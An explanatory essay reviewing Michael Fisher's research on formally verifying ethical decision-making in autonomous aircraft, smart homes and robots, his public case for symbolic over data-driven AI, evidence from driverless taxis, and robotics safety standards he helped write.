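A good pilot will break the Rules of the Air to save a life, so an agent that always obeys them is not ideal. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave an aircraft's agent a way to choose what to do when its normal plans run out. The agent gets new options from a planner, which labels each with the harms it risks. Using a ranked list of harms, the agent picks the option whose worst harm is least serious. If options tie, it counts how many harms of each rank they involve.

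In one scenario, the brakes fail as an unmanned aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The ranking of outcomes runs from 1 (damage to the unmanned aircraft itself) through 2 (hitting airport equipment) and 3 (hitting a person) to 4 (hitting a manned aircraft).

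| Option | Harms risked | Worst rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn left | own aircraft, runway lights | 2 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, a person | 3 |
| Carry straight on | a manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left, a choice few people would object to. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed the idea further in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). They showed they could verify that such an agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

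"Most ethical" here means lowest on the list, and the proof would work equally well for a terrible list. The program printed in the 2013 paper for this scenario has the four numbers the wrong way round, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. This is presumably a misprint, since the agent turned left. But an agent that applied the paper's rule to the printed numbers would fly straight on towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker could correctly confirm that it had followed its ranking.

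The ranking is also crude because it records whether an option risks a harm but not how likely or serious the harm is, so a remote chance of brushing against somebody counts the same as running them over. And the agent depends on the planner's labels, which the team wrote by hand for each scenario.

The brake-failure case supports the claim that, if the agent's beliefs are true, it always chooses the best of the planner's options according to the ranking somebody gave it. This is narrower than the claim about "the safest and most ethical decisions" in *Professor Michael Fisher*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's web page about his chair. *Formal Raising* (2026), which builds on this research, describes the result more accurately as choosing the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy".

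Fisher would probably agree. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) looked back at a robot that ranked its tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. They had verified that the robot would break the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. They wrote that they had not checked whether these preferences matched the values of the people concerned.

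Dennis and Fisher doubt that it is enough to show those people the rules and ask them to approve them, because of a smart home they had worked on. In a fire at night, the house could turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. Its designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1, for the electricity. They also gave it a respected principle from Catholic theology, the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights counted as a bad means to their safety, and the house ruled out the evacuation.

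Fisher had told Muehlhauser that even large sets of rules stay fairly transparent. Yet the published version of this model has four causal rules and two values, and its designers did not foresee what it would do. Dennis and Fisher now recommend checking the system's behaviour in specific scenarios, as well as its obedience to the theory. For instance, they would check that the house always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day. The people who built the system could not agree on how to repair the model, though Dennis and Fisher are leaning towards treating the electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, which would remove it from the causal chain that leads to the evacuation.

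## What does he argue in public about AI and robots, and does it hold up?

In public, Fisher argues that a program with readable rules should make the important decisions, while other software can do the sensing and steering. He used this design in satellites and aircraft, and has argued for it since at least 2014. Lately he has also pressed regulators and the government to act on it.

### From 2014 to 2022

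In the 2014 interview, Muehlhauser asked whether the logical agent at the top of such a system would eventually have to give way to something more flexible and probabilistic, or could keep its place even in systems that approach human-like general reasoning, perhaps several decades from now. Fisher answered that it could keep its place, and he expected it to take in other kinds of reasoning over time.

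It is too early to call that answer wrong, because he said only that a logical agent could keep the role. But large language models have since come closest to general reasoning, and they learn from data with no logical agent above them. The idea itself also has a problem, because a general reasoner has to cope with situations that nobody wrote a belief for, and the small agent Fisher wanted can reason only about things for which somebody has given it a belief.

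Fisher spoke at Lancaster University on 13 December 2017. Ben Goldsworthy was in the audience, and his notes, *Responsible Autonomy*, may not give Fisher's exact words. "I don't care who writes the rules," Fisher said, as long as somebody writes rules that can then be verified. He also called it irresponsible to use learned decisions that nobody can trace, and argued that testing such a system a few times gives no idea of what it will do in the real world.

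Goldsworthy objected that people have not agreed on a moral code in thousands of years, so different countries would write different ones, and a car might have to switch codes when it crossed a border. Fisher could reply that a model checker can handle either code. But model checking can't establish whether a code is cruel or kind, so it matters who writes the rules. Fisher's later work with Dennis on the smart home suggests that he came to care more about who writes them.

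In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) asked regulators and policymakers to legislate for and enforce minimum standards of transparency and verification. They wanted this in every industry, because software that makes its own decisions raises many of the same problems in a nuclear plant as on a wind turbine. They considered strong verification essential for high-level choices, but accepted that strong mathematical analysis might be impossible for low-level ones, such as deciding what an image shows.

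### The 2025 argument

Fisher's fullest public case came on 21 November 2025. An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse, as they did in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Fisher (2025), in *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter*, feared that another one would take robotics down with it. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Data-driven AI, his term for AI that learns from data, usually depends on data whose distribution nobody knows. Any argument that it is correct can therefore only be probabilistic, and it will make errors.
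2. Engineers therefore can't rely on it for safety-critical decisions in robots. Symbolic AI, with explicit rules that people can inspect and verify, should take all of those.
3. Its promoters have promised too much. If confidence collapses, robotics could lose government support, investment and public goodwill as well.
4. The government should therefore treat robotics and AI as linked but distinct, and should not absorb robotics into AI policy.

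He also asked for a plan to retrain AI specialists and find other uses for their hardware after a crash, even if ministers think one is unlikely. He wanted companies to copy a tool the government introduced in 2024 to help public bodies spot the risks of AI projects early.

One claim in the article no longer holds up. Fisher wrote that the practical uses of AI "appear limited to obvious pattern recognition/generation areas". In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours and that a computer had checked the proof. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about who deserves credit for the method, but on either account the work goes far beyond obvious pattern recognition.

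Fisher's scepticism about AI doing paid work was easier to defend when he wrote than it is now. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a month before Fisher's article, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic (2026) reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

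The mathematics helps his case in another way, though, because people can trust a long AI-written proof when a proof checker, which is symbolic software, has checked every step. Using a symbolic system to check what a learned system proposes is close to what Fisher wants for robots. The difficulty is that the checker needs a requirement stated as exactly as a theorem, and "drive safely down this street" is too vague.

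### Are probabilistic guarantees a defect?

Not every argument for the correctness of data-driven AI is probabilistic. Engineers can prove, for instance, that small changes to certain images will not change how a neural network labels them. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 workshop in which Fisher took part, described an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers had carried out verification on the neural networks that interpret its sonar. Proofs about small changes are narrow, however, because a network can give two similar images the same wrong label.

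Fisher's own design also ends in a probability. Suppose a model checker proves that a robot will do no harm as long as its agent's beliefs are true and its controllers work. Then for any journey:

P(harm) ≤ P(a relevant belief is false) + P(a controller fails)

If each probability on the right is one in a million, the proof guarantees that the risk of harm is at most two in a million. The proof usefully removes bad decisions from the sum, but it can't reduce the probabilities that remain. Cameras and other sensors are noisy whether a neural network or a hand-written program interprets their output, so no design can avoid probability in perception.

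In 2014, Fisher told Muehlhauser that he would like to verify properties that involve probability. One example was that when somebody makes a request, there is at least an 80% chance that the robot believes it has received the request and then intends to reply within 30 seconds.

His better objection is to relying on probabilities that nobody really knows. In his 2021 slides, Fisher wrote that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that "we don't know how wrong". He added that with complex learned controllers, even small errors in the model of the environment can have huge effects. For example, engineers who measure one error per million images in sunny weather still don't know the rate in fog. Perception in his own design has the same problem, but a rational agent can at least slow down or stop when a sensor reports low confidence.

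Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, which Fisher co-wrote, give an example of how much that can help. They compare two systems that work out where a vehicle is:

| System | How often it is right | Failures it recognises | How often the vehicle unknowingly uses a wrong position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | none | 1% |
| B | 90% | 99% | 0.1% (1% of 10%) |

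B is wrong ten times as often as A but misleads the vehicle only a tenth as often, which is a useful probabilistic guarantee.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, supports Fisher's worry about reliability. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. The exam is harder for models than everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that some model had already got wrong. Still, a drop of ten points or more is a lot for anything safety-critical.

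Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is also awkward for Fisher, because in his 2021 slides he recommended machine learning for recognising patterns, and proofs about his agents do not catch faulty perception.

### The driverless taxi test

Driverless taxis are probably the hardest test of his claim that nobody can rely on data-driven AI for safety-critical decisions. Waymo, the largest American operator, relies heavily on machine learning. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

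Waymo's own figures cover more miles and are better still. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, the company reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injury or worse, the reduction is 95%. Waymo includes crashes that were the other driver's fault, so the reductions don't come from leaving those out.

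The results vary widely by city. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that the crash rate in the Institute's study was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars are also limited to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. According to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), the Institute considers the data promising but narrow, and a trade association for insurers still wants evidence on what causes the crashes and what they cost.

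This is roughly what we would expect from Fisher's point about unknown distributions, since a guarantee from Phoenix is less reliable in San Francisco. But Waymo has responded by restricting where its cars go and recording what happens, and so far this has worked. The results count against Fisher's conclusion as he wrote it, because people already rely on these cars, which crash less than human drivers, although neither the cars nor the drivers have been formally verified.

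Two points still support his argument. The crash rate is a result for the whole car, so it doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the learned parts and how much from hand-written checks. Crash counts are also weak evidence about rare events. If a fleet drives 270 million miles without a particular kind of accident, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 90 million miles, and only if conditions stay the same. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that over-the-air software updates can significantly change how a vehicle drives. After such an update, the earlier miles are weaker evidence, whereas an engineer who updates a small rational agent can rerun the model checker overnight.

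It seems sensible for regulators to want both kinds of evidence. The 2025 article is less balanced than the 2021 slides, in which Fisher recommended verifying the agent, simulating or testing the controllers, and then testing the whole system. He also noted in the slides that tests of the whole system often give users and regulators more confidence.

The article also overstates the promise of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned and symbolic parts. Fisher expected it to help robotics "without any drawbacks of purely data-driven AI", but Farrell and colleagues write that reliability challenges remain. They also describe choosing between symbolic and learned methods as a compromise, because symbolic methods are often easier to verify and learned ones usually scale better. The article mentions only the advantage of symbolic methods.

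### Has the crash come?

The bubble Fisher described had not burst by early December 2026. The Next Web (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, put the future spending commitments of five large American companies above that figure. The same boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so it may still burst. Fisher gave no date, which makes the prediction hard to refute. His doubt that AI had transformed industry is better supported. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

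Fisher's fear that robotics would suffer in an AI crash is reasonable. James Lighthill's 1973 report to British research funders, which helped bring on the first AI winter, was especially harsh about attempts to build robots. The proposed defence is less convincing. Fisher is right that much of a robot's software, such as adaptive control or fault diagnosis, need not be AI. But an investor who has just lost money on AI may not check which parts of a robot's software are AI. Fisher accepted that scientists would lose some public trust in a crash whatever roboticists did.

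A stronger argument for a separate robotics policy, which doesn't depend on a crash, is that robots can hit people, film them in their homes and leave batteries on the seabed. Araiza-Illan and colleagues observe that a robot is harder to get rid of than an app because it still takes up space after somebody turns it off. But if AI and robotics policy are separated too neatly, neither may cover the learned software inside robots, which raises some of the hardest safety questions. The Cabinet Office now handles AI strategy, while Fisher advises the business department on robotics. This is roughly the arrangement he wanted, though nothing indicates that his article brought it about.

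### What designers should do

Fisher has also helped write guidance that engineers can use now. The most detailed is *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), from RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robotics and AI in the nuclear industry. Fisher wrote it with Matt Luckcuck (the first author), Louise Dennis and three people who worked at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which decides whether nuclear sites in Britain are safe enough to operate. The principles supplement existing standards and are not regulations themselves.

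They turn Fisher's argument into instructions for designers. Designers should use opaque learned software only where necessary, and avoid systems that keep learning after deployment. A learned classifier should never drive the motors directly. A "governor", a simpler component that engineers can analyse, should check the classifier's output before it reaches the motors. Designers should also keep remote control as a backup and ask front-line workers which tasks they would most like to hand over.

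One principle goes too far by requiring a robot's makers to demonstrate, before users or operators come near it, that it cannot harm them "under any circumstance, including failures". Nobody can demonstrate that for a machine with moving parts, for the same reasons Fisher gives when he warns about models of the real world. Elsewhere the authors ask for "adequately safe" systems, a standard that a regulator can assess.

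In 2021 Fisher also criticised the popular shortcut of building an autonomous system, letting it act freely, and adding a monitor that raises the alarm when it is about to do something bad. The principles recommend such monitors, but as an addition to checks that engineers make before the robot starts work.

For non-physical harms, the nuclear principles refer designers to BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Its main idea is the ethical hazard, which includes psychological and social harm as well as injury. BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* gives two examples, the dehumanisation of people and over-dependence on robots. BSI (2023) explains that a designer should look for such hazards over the robot's whole life and remove them or reduce the risk. With a care robot, that could mean asking whether its owner will stop seeing other people.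 The first edition appeared in 2016 and the current one in March 2023. In the University of Manchester's *Committees*, Fisher describes himself as "particularly involved" in the standard, which doesn't establish how much of it he wrote.

IEEE 7009-2024, published in July 2024, provides a baseline of methods for designing fail-safe mechanisms (IEEE, 2024). According to StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, it sets out how to test and grade how safely a system fails, from weak to strong, and what to do about a poor grade. Testing the convoy vehicles this way would have been useful, because their verified agent had no plan for a failing radio link.

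Volunteers wrote the standard in a working group chaired by Kenneth Wallace. Fisher was a member and is listed fourth of eight authors on *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), a paper Marie Farrell led on how the draft was developing. The paper lists wear, environmental stress and the system's inadequate model of its environment as causes of failure. An inadequate model is the weak point in proofs about an agent's beliefs, so the standard covers some of what those proofs leave out.

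The responsible robotics road map is broader and less exact. It came out of a September 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Fisher is the first-named author of the seminar's report, *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics (Dagstuhl Seminar 23371)* (Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, 2024), and the corresponding author of the final road map, which lists its 31 authors alphabetically. The final road map assigns responsibility for what robots do to people, not to the robots.

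They want an independent organisation to inspect a robot before it goes into public spaces, through seven procedures that include practical tests and reviews of the software and the risk assessment. Designers should also plan for repair and disposal, collect as little private data as possible, and be able to justify any energy-intensive machine learning. People should be able to ask an autonomous robot "Why did you do that?" and get a clear and truthful answer. Such explanations have been a theme of Fisher's for years.

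The road map is also more careful about who writes the rules than the Lancaster talk is. It lists conflicts between goals and values as a long-term problem for policy experts and regulators, with help from engineers, social scientists, philosophers and citizens. It doesn't explain how these people should settle disagreements, and it acknowledges that most of its authors come from rich Western countries and that it leaves out the law.

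The road map also mentions that other researchers worry about AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including the possibility that people lose control of it, but does not assess how likely that is. In the interview, talks and articles discussed here, Fisher does not say whether AI could cause human extinction, so his view is unknown.
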